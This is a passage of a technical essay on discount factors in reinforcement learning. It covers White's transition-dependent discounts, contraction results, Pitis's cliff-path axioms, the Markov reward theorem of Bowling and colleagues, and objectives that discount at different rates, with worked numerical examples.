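This explanation is plausible for γ = 0.99. With soft termination, the taxi gains about 15 points per 100 steps from free pickups and drop-offs (again counting complete trips) and loses about 6 for turns, so a policy that makes deliveries should rank well above one that doesn't. If the computed policy makes no deliveries, the computation went wrong.

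At low discounts there is a simpler explanation. White relies on the identity with average reward, but an algorithm that chooses the best action in each state may not find the policy with the best average, as the junction of the two loops showed. At γ = 0.5, a drop-off four steps after a turn adds only about 0.06 to the return, while even a right turn with a passenger reduces it by 0.1. The taxi therefore gets a higher return by driving straight on, even with exact arithmetic.

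White concludes that subgoals can make a long task easier to solve, because the calculation no longer has to carry small differences across the whole task. The comparison partly supports this. Both transition-dependent versions worked without a search for the right constant, but the designer had to know in advance to mark the step where the passenger is picked up.

### Options and predictions as tasks

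Two older ideas fit into the same four-part description. The first is the option, which Sutton, Precup and Singh introduced in 1999. An option is a reusable piece of behaviour, such as "drive to the nearest platform". It consists of a policy, a set of states in which it can start, and a probability β(s) of stopping in each state. White turns it into a task by setting

γ(s,a,s') = 1 − β(s')

and giving an interest of 1 to the states where the option can start and 0 to all others. The rewards are those of the environment. If an option stops with probability 0.2 on reaching a certain state, later rewards keep 80% of their weight, by the same reasoning that turns a constant discount into a chance of survival. White's version is more general, since the stopping rule can depend on the whole transition and the interest can take values between 0 and 1.

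The second is the general value function, which Sutton and colleagues introduced in 2011 with a system called Horde. The designer chooses a "reward" that measures whatever they want to predict, and the value function then serves as the prediction. Horde learned many predictions at once from a single stream of experience, each with its own state-dependent discount.

White's example is the probability that the taxi hits a wall under a given policy. A movement action that hits a wall leaves the taxi in the same cell, so the discount is 0 on any transition (s, move, s). If the "reward" is 1 on those transitions and 0 elsewhere, and all other discounts are 1, the value is the probability of ever hitting a wall. A state-dependent discount can't mark a collision without an added state, because the taxi can be in the same cell without having hit anything.

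### When the values are well defined

With a constant γ below 1 and bounded rewards, every return is finite. White's chain has a discount of 1 on every transition but one, so a different argument is needed to guarantee that its returns are finite.

The guarantee concerns the Bellman operator, which updates all value estimates at once. For a policy π, it replaces the estimate v(s) with

(Tv)(s) = Σ π(s,a) Pr(s,a,s') [r(s,a,s') + γ(s,a,s')v(s')]

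where the sum runs over all actions a and next states s'. The operator is a contraction if applying it to any two sets of estimates reduces the distance between them by at least some fixed factor below 1. There is then exactly one set of correct values, and repeated updates approach it from any starting point. For a constant discount, the factor is γ.

White's result requires finitely many states and actions and a policy with a unique long-run distribution over states. The policy must have a positive chance of making at least one transition with a discount below 1. The proof also assumes that the policy can get from any state to any other, so the agent keeps returning to that transition.

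If the discount is 1 on every transition under the policy, adding 1 to all the estimates adds 1 to all the updated estimates, so the distance between the original and shifted estimates never shrinks. For example, if the policy is to always go left in the chain, the agent stays in s₁ and receives −1 forever, so its return is minus infinity.

A single discount below 1 is enough for the updates to converge, but it does not ensure that every update reduces the distance between two sets of estimates. White's lemma states that every update does, for a distance that weights each state by how often the policy visits it. The chain is a counterexample when each update looks one step ahead. The policy of always going right visits the three states equally often. Suppose two sets of estimates differ by 1 in s₂ and agree elsewhere. After one update they differ by 1 in s₁ instead, so they are as far apart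 as before. After a second update they agree everywhere, because the only transition into s₁ has a discount of 0. The lemma is therefore too strong, but the values it is meant to guarantee still exist. Starting from estimates of 0, three updates give exactly −3, −2 and −1.

Yu, Mahmood and Sutton (2017), in *On Generalized Bellman Equations and Temporal-Difference Learning*, allow state-dependent discounts anywhere from 0 to 1 and assume only that the equation for the values can be inverted. They prove that the update is a contraction when each state's error is divided by a suitable weight, such as the expected time until the process ends. In the chain these weights are 3, 2 and 1. An error of 1 counts as 1/2 in s₂ and as 1/3 after an update moves it to s₁, so each update shrinks the distance by a third or more.

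### What the proof leaves out

White's result covers evaluating one policy at a time, not finding the best one. No guarantee of this kind could cover every policy in the chain, because the policy of always going left has no finite value.

Other results cover the search, but under different restrictions. *Transition Based Discount Factor for Model Free Algorithms in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that Q-learning converges to the optimal values with transition-dependent discounts. The proof requires every discount to be below 1, which rules out White's chain. Wang and colleagues make a similar assumption for their state-dependent discounts.

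In some economic models, a person's patience varies with the state of the economy, and the discount factor can temporarily rise above 1. Stachurski and Zhang (2019), in *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting*, require only that the expected product of the discounts falls below 1 after some number of steps, from every starting state. An optimal policy then exists, and the standard algorithms find it, although a single update may not bring the estimates closer to the correct values. But their discount depends on conditions that the decision-maker can't influence. Their framework therefore doesn't cover the taxi, which affects its discount by choosing when to pick up its passenger.

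*Perov's Contraction Principle and Dynamic Programming with Stochastic Discounting* (Toda, 2021) replaces the requirement that the discount be below 1 with a more general condition, that the matrix of transition probabilities multiplied by discounts has a spectral radius below 1. The spectral radius is the size of the largest eigenvalue, and when it is below 1, repeated multiplication by the matrix shrinks any error to 0. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) shows that this is enough for a contraction after several updates, if a single such matrix limits how far an update can spread the differences between estimates. No matrix meets both conditions for a search over all policies in the chain, because it would have to cover the policy of always going left, which stays in s₁ with a discount of 1.

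White also describes a failure unrelated to termination. Many algorithms use a parameter λ to mix one-step targets with longer ones. If λ varies between transitions, a single update can increase the distance between estimates even when the discount is a constant 0.99. White gives a two-state example and recommends a different weighting of the states, called emphatic weighting, for such cases.

The contraction factor f also limits the error of approximate values. The learned values can be at most 1/(1−f) times as far from the true values as the best values the approximation could represent. For a taxi that moves at random, with one-step targets, White calculates f = 0.989 with the episodic discounts and 0.990 with a constant discount of 0.99, which give limits of about 91 and 100. Using hard instead of soft termination at the pickup did not change f. Making endings more frequent, so that 10%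 of the states led to one within five steps on every path, lowered f to 0.898 and the limit to about 10.

### Whether the discount has to depend on the transition

White claims that one formalism can cover both episodic and continuing tasks only if the discount depends on the transition. Read on its own, this claim is too strong, and a proof in an appendix to the same paper shows why.

The proof turns any task with transition-dependent discounts into one with state-dependent discounts by adding a new state in the middle of each transition. The agent receives its reward on the way into the new state, where the discount is γ(s,a,s'), and then continues to s' with no further reward and a discount of 1. Every original state keeps its value under every policy, so the policies rank in the same order. White therefore says that the two kinds of discount can represent the same tasks. Transition-dependent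 discounts are needed only if the designer is not allowed to add states.

With n states and |A| actions, the construction can produce up to |A|n² + n states. For the taxi domain, which has 2,000 states and six actions, that is about 24 million. Most tasks need fewer. The chain needs one extra state, and the taxi needs to record only whether its last action was a successful pickup, which at most doubles the number of states.

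A constant discount is enough for the taxi if the designer may also change the transition probabilities. Hard termination at the pickup becomes a move to an absorbing state. For soft termination, about 90% of pickups move to that state and the rest continue normally, with γ = 0.99 throughout. Expected returns from the start are unchanged, but most simulated trips now end at the pickup and a program has to restart them.

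White's better argument is that transition-dependent discounts are more convenient when many tasks share an environment. Without them, each prediction in a system like Horde, which has its own discount, would also need its own added states. The predictions could no longer share one model of the environment, and every algorithm would need special rules for states that don't exist. With transition-dependent discounts, the designer changes only one function for each task.

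This advantage is smaller for a designer with only one task, and some formalisms make adding a state easy. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) treats the discount as a state variable with its own equation for how it changes, so a designer can write the taxi's pickup into that equation.

The equivalence does not determine which discounts a designer should choose. White's formalism allows any discount between 0 and 1 on any transition, including the discount that kept the taxi circling its pickup point. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) addresses the choice by examining what rational preferences require.

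## The cliff paths: preferences that no constant discount can represent

Silviu Pitis's *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* starts with an agent that walks forever along the side of a cliff, which has three parallel paths (high, middle and low). At each step the agent can stay on its path or jump down to the next one, but it can't climb back up. The designer gives each of seven routes a utility, a number for how good the whole route is.

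| Route | Starts on | What the agent does | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | high | stays forever | 50 |
| b | middle | stays forever | 0 |
| c | low | stays forever | 100 |
| d | high | jumps to the middle, then to the low path | 70 |
| e | middle | jumps to the low path | 80 |
| f | high | stays one step, then follows d | 60 |
| g | middle | stays one step, then follows e | 70 |

These preferences look rational. The low path is the best place to be, and waiting one step before leaving either of the other paths lowers the value by 10. An agent that never jumps is much better off on the high path than on the middle one.

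### What a constant discount implies

Suppose the designer wants a Markov reward and γ = 0.9 to produce these utilities. A route's value is its first reward plus 0.9 times the value of the rest, so each reward follows by subtraction:

- staying on the low path: 100 − 0.9 × 100 = 10
- jumping from middle to low: 80 − 0.9 × 100 = −10
- staying on the middle path: 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2
- jumping from high to middle: 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2
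- staying on the high path: 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3

Routes c to g fix all five rewards, and these rewards also determine the values of a and b. Staying on the high path forever gives −3 at every step, for a discounted total of −30. Staying on the middle path gives −2 at every step, which totals −20. The intended utilities were 50 for the high path and 0 for the middle path, so both values are wrong and their order is reversed.

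No other γ below 1 helps. Each step spent staying on the middle path has reward 70 − 80γ, and each step spent staying on the high path has reward 60 − 70γ, a difference of 10 − 10γ. Summed over infinitely many steps with discounting, this difference becomes (10 − 10γ)/(1 − γ) = 10, so the middle path's return is higher by exactly 10 for every such γ.

| γ | High path forever | Middle path forever |
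|---|---|---|
| Intended | 50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 60 |
| 0.875 | −10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −30 | −20 |
| 0.99 | −930 | −920 |

With a constant discount γ, if waiting one step lowers utility by 10, waiting forever must lower it by 10/(1−γ), whichever path the agent waits on. But under the intended utilities, waiting forever lowers utility by 20 on the high path (from 70 to 50) and by 80 on the middle path (from 80 to 0).

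### Seven axioms

To test whether the utilities are irrational, Pitis sets out axioms for preferences over prospects. A prospect (s,Π) is a starting state s and a complete plan Π for acting from there, which may depend on what happens along the way. These preferences must not depend on the time or on earlier history. A designer can always arrange this by including in the state any history that matters.

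1. Asymmetry: nobody prefers p to q and also q to p.
2. Negative transitivity: if p is no better than q, and q no better than r, then p is no better than r.
3. Independence: if p is better than q, then a gamble between p and r is better than the same gamble between q and r.
4. Continuity: if p is better than q and q better than r, then some gamble between p and r is better than q and another is worse. Nothing is infinitely good or bad.
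5. Irrelevance of unrealizable actions: two plans that produce the same behaviour from s are equally good from s.
6. Dynamic consistency: the agent ranks plans for the future in the same order just before it takes an action and just after.
7. Horizon continuity: following Π for n steps and then switching to another plan becomes as good as following Π forever, as n grows.

The first four axioms are the standard ones from von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theory. The fifth covers cases like the two coin policies in the corridor, which differed only at a door the robot never reached.

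The sixth rules out plans that the agent will later abandon. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) gives an example with the hyperbolic weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, … for successive delays. Offered $1 now or $1.10 one step later, the agent takes the $1. If the two payments are 365 and 366 steps away, it prefers the $1.10. But if it applies the same weights afresh at step 365, it takes the $1.

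The seventh requires the importance of future events to shrink toward zero as they get more distant. An undiscounted agent that can postpone a reward of 1 indefinitely violates it, because the reward is worth 1 after any finite delay but 0 if the agent postpones it forever.

### From the axioms to a discount

The first four axioms imply that every prospect has a utility U(s,Π), and that the utility of a gamble is the expected utility of its outcomes. These utilities are unique except for the choice of zero and unit, which is also how Celsius and Fahrenheit differ.

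Now fix a state s and an action a, and consider all the plans the agent could follow afterwards. There are two ways to score a plan Π. One is U(s,aΠ), the utility of taking a and then following Π. The other is E[U(s',Π)], the expected utility of following Π once the agent has taken a. Dynamic consistency requires both scores to rank all plans, and all gambles between plans, in the same order. Two scales that agree on every gamble can differ only in their zero and unit, so

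U(s,aΠ) = R(s,a) + Γ(s,a)E[U(s',Π)]

where Γ is positive. R shifts the zero and Γ changes the unit. They are the same for every plan Π, but they can vary with s and a. A constant discount below 1 satisfies all seven axioms, as does an episodic task with γ = 1. The axioms don't imply that Γ is constant, though.

Pitis offers this as a justification for the formalism that White had proposed on practical grounds, but the two don't match exactly. In Pitis's version, Γ can't be 0, so termination needs an absorbing state. Γ also doesn't depend on s', because dynamic consistency relates the agent's preferences before and after its action, not before and after the next state is drawn.

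Both differences disappear if we start from preferences over finished trajectories. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) add to the four standard axioms the requirement that what has already happened must not affect how the agent ranks what comes next. They derive a reward and a positive multiplier for every transition (s,a,s'). *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) later generalised this axiom. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) also allow events after which the agent is indifferent between all futures, and these events have a multiplier of 0.

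Pitis avoids trajectories because they leave out what could have happened. If two walks along a cliff both end safely but one risked a fall, it is unclear whether they should count as equally good. A prospect includes the risk, which removes this ambiguity. However, nobody can observe preferences over prospects directly, because a real agent only chooses between plans that start from its current state.

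### The discounts that fit the cliff

If the agent stays on a path forever, the recursion gives R = (1−Γ) × U(staying forever). Staying one step and then leaving is therefore worth a weighted average of staying forever and leaving at once. On the high path,

60 = (1−Γ) × 50 + Γ × 70

which gives Γ = 0.5 and R = 25. On the middle path,

70 = (1−Γ) × 0 + Γ × 80

which gives Γ = 0.875 and R = 0. The seven utilities don't settle the discounts on the other three moves, and the paper's supplement uses 0.9 for each.

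| Move | R | Γ | Resulting utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay low | 10 | 0.9 | 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 100 |
| Jump from middle to low | −10 | 0.9 | −10 + 0.9 × 100 = 80 |
| Stay middle | 0 | 0.875 | 0 + 0.875 × 80 = 70 |
| Jump from high to middle | −2 | 0.9 | −2 + 0.9 × 80 = 70 |
| Stay high | 25 | 0.5 | 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60 |

Longer delays bring the utility closer to that of staying forever. Waiting one, two or three steps on the high path gives utilities of 60, 55 and 52.5, approaching 50. On the middle path, the same delays give 70, 61.25 and about 53.6, approaching 0. Horizon continuity therefore holds, and so do the other axioms. The utilities are rational by this standard, so the problem is the assumption of a constant discount.

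Γ is easy to read off a table, but it would be hard to elicit from people. Pitis points out that raising a discount from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant reward by more than 10%. It might be easier to ask people for long-run quantities, such as the total weight each state receives over the future.

### Could other rewards keep the order?

A designer who cares only about the order of the seven routes can still use a constant discount. With γ = 0.9, the designer can set the reward for staying to 5 on the high path, 0 on the middle and 10 on the low, and the rewards for the two jumps to 0 and −10. Routes a to g then have values of 50, 0, 100, 72, 80, 69.8 and 72, which is the intended order, including the tie between d and g.

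This reward gets gambles wrong. In the original preferences, f is exactly as good as an even chance of a or d, but with the new rewards f is worth 69.8 and the gamble is worth 61.

The order fails too once we consider more routes. Compare two from the high path:

- jump, wait one step on the middle path, jump again: −2 + 0.9 × 70 = 61
- wait one step on the high path, then jump twice: 60

Under a constant discount, the value of the first route minus that of the second is

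D = (1−γ)R(jump from high) + γR(stay middle) − R(stay high)

If the agent waits forever instead of for one step, the difference becomes D/(1−γ), which has the same sign. So any constant discount that ranks the first route higher must also rank jumping to the middle path and staying there above never leaving the high path. But the intended utilities are in the opposite order, with −2 for jumping to the middle path and staying there and 50 for never leaving the high path.

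In the original version, routes a and b start in different places, so no agent chooses between them, and Pitis has to imagine a choice made before the agent knows where it will start. This version avoids that possible objection because all four routes start on the high path. The result also doesn't depend on plans that count steps. An agent that waits with probability 0.1 at every step does slightly better by waiting on the middle path (69.01) than on the high path (68.95), while an agent that always waits does far better on the high path.

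### Discounts above 1

Only horizon continuity limits the size of Γ, and it does so over the long run rather than at each step. Γ for a move must be below 1 if the agent can repeat that move with certainty, as on the high path, but it can be larger if chance can interrupt the repetition.

In the supplement's example, staying on the high path becomes risky. Half the time the agent trips and slides to the middle path, from where it jumps to the low path for a utility of 80. Trying to stay has R = 25 and Γ = 1.2. The utility X of always trying to stay satisfies

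X = 25 + 1.2(0.5X + 0.5 × 80) = 73 + 0.6X

so X = 182.5. It is finite because the agent gets to try again only half the time, and 1.2 × 0.5 is below 1.

The survival interpretation doesn't cover a discount factor of 1.2, since a probability can't exceed 1. But a model of government spending that Stachurski and Zhang cite does include a shock that raises the discount factor to 1.02.

Meyer (1976) and Epstein (1983) derived nearly the same recursion but concluded that the factor can't exceed 1. They assume that every conceivable trajectory has a utility, that these utilities are bounded, and that at least one trajectory τ has nonzero utility. If Γ(s,a) were above 1, repeating (s,a) forever would be worth R(1 + Γ + Γ² + …), which is finite only if R = 0. But if R = 0, putting (s,a) in front of τ n times gives a trajectory with utility ΓⁿU(τ), which grows without limit in magnitude as n increases,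 so the utilities can't be bounded.

Pitis has two replies. The first is that a trajectory has no utility of its own in the new framework. Its value is the sum of its discounted rewards, which may be infinite. An agent that never trips would collect 25(1 + 1.2 + 1.44 + …), but never tripping has probability 0, and every prospect still has a finite utility. The second reply is that the argument relies on trajectories that may be impossible. A chess player can't open with the pawn move e4 and then keep playing e4, so there is no reason to demand a preference about such a game.

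The chess reply is convincing where the rules prevent repetition. It doesn't help with the tripping agent, which can repeat its move any finite number of times. Someone who accepts that example must accept that a lucky run of 30 steps, with a probability of about one in a billion, is worth tens of thousands on a scale where the low path is worth 100. Anyone who thinks utilities of possible histories should be bounded has a reason to side with Meyer and Epstein.

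### A constant discount that still finds the best policy

The cliff example has less force if the designer only wants the agent to end up with the best policy. Let U*(s) be the utility of acting optimally from s, and U*(s,a) the utility of taking a and acting optimally afterwards. For any constant γ from 0 up to but not including 1, define

R(s,a) = U*(s,a) − γE[U*(s')]

If the agent acts optimally after the next step, its discounted continuation value is γE[U*(s')]. Adding this to the reward gives U*(s,a), so every action has its correct utility as long as the agent makes no later mistakes, and the same policy is optimal. Pitis calls the resulting task the optimizing MDP (Markov decision process) and proves that, for each γ, only this reward reproduces all these values.

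On the cliff, U* is 70, 80 and 100 for the high, middle and low paths. At γ = 0.9 the formula gives 10, −10, −2, −2 and −3, which are the rewards we derived at the start. The reward that gives routes a and b values of −30 and −20 also leads the agent straight down to the low path, as the designer wants.

However, the designer must already know U* to write down the optimizing reward, so the reward contains much of the solution. It differs from the optimal advantage, U*(s,a) − U*(s), only by a shaping term with ψ = U*, of the kind that Ng, Harada and Russell proved leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The optimal advantage is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) shows that an agent with the optimal advantage as its reward has the same optimal policies whatever γ is, and can find one just by taking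 the action with the highest immediate reward.

The optimal advantage is −10 for staying on the high or middle path and 0 for every other move. It measures how much value the agent loses by making one mistake and then acting optimally. This loss is the same on both paths. The advantage doesn't measure the loss from repeating the mistake forever.

### When the agent never reaches the optimum

At γ = 0.9, never leaving the high path and never leaving the middle path both appear to cost 100 compared with acting optimally. For an agent that stays on one path, the true loss is the apparent loss multiplied by

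(1−γ)/(1−Γ)

This factor is 0.2 on the high path and 0.8 on the middle, so the true losses are 20 and 80. Pitis proves a matrix version for any policy in a finite environment. With one entry per state in each vector,

u* − u^π = (I − Γ^πT^π)⁻¹(I − γT^π)(v* − v^π)

Here u contains the true utilities, v contains the values in the optimizing MDP, T^π contains the transition probabilities under the policy π, and Γ^π has the discounts on its diagonal. A policy with no apparent loss has no true loss, but when two policies are both imperfect, the one with the smaller apparent loss can have the larger true loss.

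Suppose an agent starts on the high path and never discovers the jump from the middle to the low path. The optimizing reward at γ = 0.9 has the correct optimal policy, but under it staying on the high path is worth −30, while moving to the middle path and staying there is worth −20. The agent therefore moves to the middle path, the best option it knows of, and gets a true utility of −2 instead of 50.

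Pitis suspects this situation may be normal. Humans, the only general-purpose agents known when the paper appeared, fall well short of optimal behaviour, and preferences about the world may be so complex that all agents fall well short. Instead of using a variable discount, a designer could have the agent first choose among goals, since preferences among goals may be easier to state correctly, and then train it on a separate constant-discount task for each goal.

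In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) also argue that judging a reward by its optimal policy is too narrow, especially for an agent that learns while performing its task. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how closely a person's ranking of behaviours matches the ranking that a reward and discount produce, from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

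We can compare five routes from the high path: jumping twice without waiting, the two routes with a one-step wait, and the two with an endless wait. The optimizing reward at γ = 0.9 orders nine of the ten pairs correctly and reverses one, for a score of 0.8. A check of the optimal policy would miss this reversal. The score reflects it only because the comparison includes both routes with an endless wait.

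### Would extra states repair the example?

The proof assumes one state per path. A designer could keep the constant discount and add information to the state instead.

The method that gave the taxi a constant discount also works for the cliff, with one extra bit. γ stays at 0.9, and the bit is a flag that, once set, turns all later rewards to 0. Staying on the high path for a step sets the flag with probability 4/9, and staying on the middle path sets it with probability 1/36. The future therefore has weight 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5 on the high path and 0.9 × 35/36 = 0.875 on the middle path. With R from the earlier table, every route and every gamble has its intended utility.

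The random draw could not be replaced by a record of the agent's past that takes only finitely many values and updates deterministically. During a long wait on one path, such a record would eventually start to repeat. Over each repetition, the difference in value between jumping after n steps and never jumping would then shrink by an average factor of γ per step. The intended utilities require this factor to be 0.5 on the high path and 0.875 on the middle path, so no constant γ could match both.

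A record with unlimited values also works. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) combines objectives by adding a running product of discount ratios to the state, one number per objective. The cliff needs only one number, y, which starts at 1. The agent multiplies y by Γ/γ after each move, and every reward is multiplied by the current y. Staying on the high path then gives rewards of 25, 13.9, 7.7 and so on. Discounted at 0.9, these become 25, 12.5, 6.25 and so on, which add up to 50.

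Moghimi and colleagues add the time and the rewards collected so far to the state, which lets an agent follow a discount that depends on delay, such as the hyperbolic one. On Atari games, they report better performance than an earlier method whose policy ignored the time. Adding only the time would not solve the cliff example, because two agents can reach the middle path at the same time by different routes and have accumulated different discounts.

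So the objection succeeds, because a designer who can enlarge the state doesn't need a variable discount to represent these preferences. Discounts above 1 are harder to remove. The flag would need a negative probability to produce them. The running product can represent them, but the tripping agent's rewards would then grow by a third with every step it stays up, without limit.

The flag also makes learning harder. After three steps of waiting on the high path, rewards have stopped in 83% of attempts, so most of the agent's experience contains no information about the value of later moves. With Γ in the learning target, every attempt provides this information.

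## Preferences that fix the discount, and objectives that discount at different rates

Pitis (2019) derives the discount from axioms that do not mention it. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Michael Bowling, John Martin, David Abel and Will Dabney include the discount in an axiom as they work out which goals a designer can express as a sum of rewards. Their axiom also lets the designer determine each discount from a choice between two lotteries.

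The designer has preferences over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries on those histories. Histories can differ in length, and one of them is empty. The environment limits which lotteries the agent can bring about but isn't part of the goal, so the designer can state the goal before knowing how the environment works.

### Turning a discount into a choice

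The four standard axioms of expected utility give every lottery a utility u. Let t be a single transition, here an observation and the action that follows it, and let t·A be the lottery A with t put in front. If t has the discount γ(t), then putting t in front of two lotteries A and B should shrink the difference between them by that factor:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

Nobody can observe utilities directly, so Bowling and colleagues turn this equation into a statement about choices. Moving the negative terms across gives

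u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A)

If we divide both sides by 1 + γ(t), the coefficients on each side add up to 1, so each side is the expected utility of a lottery. The designer must therefore be indifferent between these two:

- t·A with probability 1/(1+γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1+γ(t)), and otherwise A

The axiom, called temporal γ-indifference, requires this for every transition t and every pair A and B, with γ(t) between 0 and 1. When γ(t) = 1, both lotteries are coin flips between A and B that differ only in which one comes after t. The designer then doesn't mind which history the transition delays, even if one is much better than the other.

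Suppose t is a delivery robot's wait for a lift, A is delivering a parcel, and B is the empty history. The designer compares two lotteries. In the first, the robot waits and then delivers with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. In the second, it waits for nothing with probability p, and otherwise delivers at once. At p = 0.5 the second is better, because the chance of delivery is the same and the parcel never has to wait. As p rises, the first lottery makes delivery more likely and the second makes it less likely. If the designer is indifferent at p = 0.625, then

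γ(t) = (1−p)/p = 0.375/0.625 = 0.6

We can check this by giving delivery a utility of 10 and the wait a reward of −1. Waiting and then delivering is worth −1 + 0.6 × 10 = 5, so the first lottery is worth 0.625 × 5 = 3.125. The second is worth 0.625 × (−1) + 0.375 × 10, which is also 3.125. The two lotteries would be equal whatever the wait's reward, since both include the wait with the same probability.

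The axiom requires the break-even probability to be the same for every other pair of histories. If the designer were indifferent at p = 0.6 when the parcel contained medicine, the discount for the same wait would be 0.67, and no single γ(t) could represent both preferences. The designer would have to include the parcel's contents in the observation, which would make the two waits different transitions.

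### The Markov reward theorem

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy the four standard axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if a Markov reward r and a transition-dependent discount γ reproduce them, with

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every transition t and history h, and u = 0 for the empty history. The main step is short. Let r(t) be the utility of t alone, and apply the axiom with A = h and B = the empty history. The term containing the empty history drops out, which leaves the recursion. The theorem also has a version in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

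The reward is unique except for its scale. A designer can double every reward without changing the preferences they represent, but can't add a constant to all of them, because the histories differ in length. The discount is also fixed, unless the designer is indifferent between all histories, in which case any discount represents those preferences.

The paper includes an algorithm that recovers both functions. It sorts the one-step histories and the histories that repeat a single transition twice, and finds their utilities by searching for break-even lotteries. Since a repeated transition has utility r(t) + γ(t)r(t), the discount is

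γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1

Two waits for the lift have a utility of −1.6 and one has a utility of −1, so γ = 0.6 again. The formula fails when a transition has a reward of 0, as most transitions do in a task that rewards only the goal. For those transitions, the designer can use γ(t) = [u(t·h) − u(t)]/u(h), where h is a third history with nonzero utility.

The preferences fix γ(t), so they also determine what kind of task the agent faces, and the designer doesn't choose this separately. If γ(t) is 1 everywhere, the objective is total or average reward. If it is a constant below 1, the objective is the usual discounted one. If it is 0 on some transitions, the task is episodic, as in White's chain.

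### Comparing policies that never stop

The theorem covers finite histories, but a policy in a continuing task produces an infinite one. Bowling and colleagues connect the two with a rule of eventual dominance. One policy is at least as good as another if there is some number of steps N such that its n-step lottery is at least as good for every n greater than N. This means its running total of reward must eventually match or exceed the other policy's and never drop below it again.

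With no discount, loop A has earned 5 after five steps and loop B has earned nothing. After ten steps, A has earned 10 and B 20, and B stays ahead from then on, so B ranks first. The paper proves that a policy with a higher average reward than another always ends up ahead for good in this way. The rule can also separate policies that tie on average reward. For example, the robot that switches to B after a million laps of A stays 5 million behind one that took B from the start.

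However, the rule doesn't rank every pair of policies. Suppose one policy earns 1, 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on, while another earns 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on. Their running totals are 1, 1, 3, 3, 5 and 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, so the lead changes at every step and neither policy eventually dominates. The resulting ordering of policies is therefore incomplete, even though the designer's preferences over finite histories are complete. Bowling and colleagues present the rule as a simple option among several for handling infinite sequences.

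### Rewards that arrive already discounted

The designer and the agent often observe different things. The designer might watch a whole warehouse while the robot sees only what is in front of its camera. The theorem then applies to the designer's observations, and the designer has to pass the result on to the agent. Bowling and colleagues have the designer multiply each reward by all the discounts so far and send only the product, so the agent sums these products.

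Multiplying each reward by the running product of the discounts keeps the usual interface of one number per step, but the same transition then gives different rewards at different times. If γ is always 0.9, a coin worth 1 on the first step is worth 0.35 on the eleventh. The agent can't predict these rewards unless its state includes the time or the running product. The alternative, which the paper mentions but doesn't adopt, is to send the reward and the discount separately, as White does.

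### The earlier axiom

The theorem builds on Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's memorylessness axiom, which requires that the past not affect how the agent ranks what comes next. The axiom doesn't restrict the size of the differences between the ranked options, so the multiplier can be any positive number, even above 1.

This allows some surprising preferences. Suppose a robot can travel to a junction by a scenic road, with reward 3 and multiplier 0.1, or a plain road, with reward 1 and multiplier 1. From the junction it can reach a good destination worth 5 or a worse one worth 4. The scenic road is the better first leg and the good destination is the better second leg, but together they are worth 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.5, less than the 1 + 4 = 5 for the plain road and the worse destination. To rule this out, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, additivity, under which the strength of a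 preference about the future doesn't depend on what came before. All multipliers are then 1, and the utility is a plain sum of rewards.

Bowling and colleagues show that both axioms are special cases of theirs. They write that temporal γ-indifference is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) can be any nonnegative number, but their proof assumes that γ(t) is positive, and the equivalence fails at 0. A transition with discount 0, which represents termination, makes all later histories equally good, even if the designer would otherwise prefer some to others. Temporal γ-indifference allows such transitions, but memorylessness forbids them.

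Shakerinava and colleagues later dropped the continuity axiom, which lets some things matter infinitely more than others. Each reward then becomes a list of numbers, and the discount on a transition becomes a matrix. A later number in the list counts only when all the earlier ones tie.

### Work and play

The discussion so far has assumed one set of preferences. In a 2023 paper, Pitis considers an agent that has to combine several, such as a household robot that serves two people who differ in patience. Even if each person's preferences satisfy every axiom, the combined preferences may not.

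In Pitis's example, an agent chooses each day between work and play. A day of play gives a reward of 0.5 on the play objective, which has a discount of 0.5. A day of work gives 0.3 on the work objective, which has a discount of 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding the two discounted totals. The table shows how much play or work on a later day adds to this sum, as seen from the first day.

| Days from now | Weight on play | Weight on work | A day of play | A day of work |
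|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.125 | 0.243 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.0005 | 0.105 |

The best plan is to play today and work every day after that. It is worth 3.20, compared with 3.00 for working every day and 3.18 for playing twice first. But an agent that replans the next day with equal weights is back in the first row of the table, so it plays again. It ends up playing every day, which is worth only 1.00. Ten days in, the agent still weights work and play equally, whereas the original plan gave work about 350 times the weight of play.

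No Markov reward can produce the best plan. The agent is in the same state every day, so a policy that depends only on the state can't change from one day to the next. A transition-dependent discount doesn't help either. If R is the reward for playing and Γ the discount, then playing once before working gives 3.20 = R + 3.00Γ, and playing twice gives 3.18 = R + 3.20Γ. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives Γ = −0.1. The discount would have to be negative because the agent at first prefers playing once more to going straight to work, and a day of play reverses that preference.

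### Why the weights can't stay fixed

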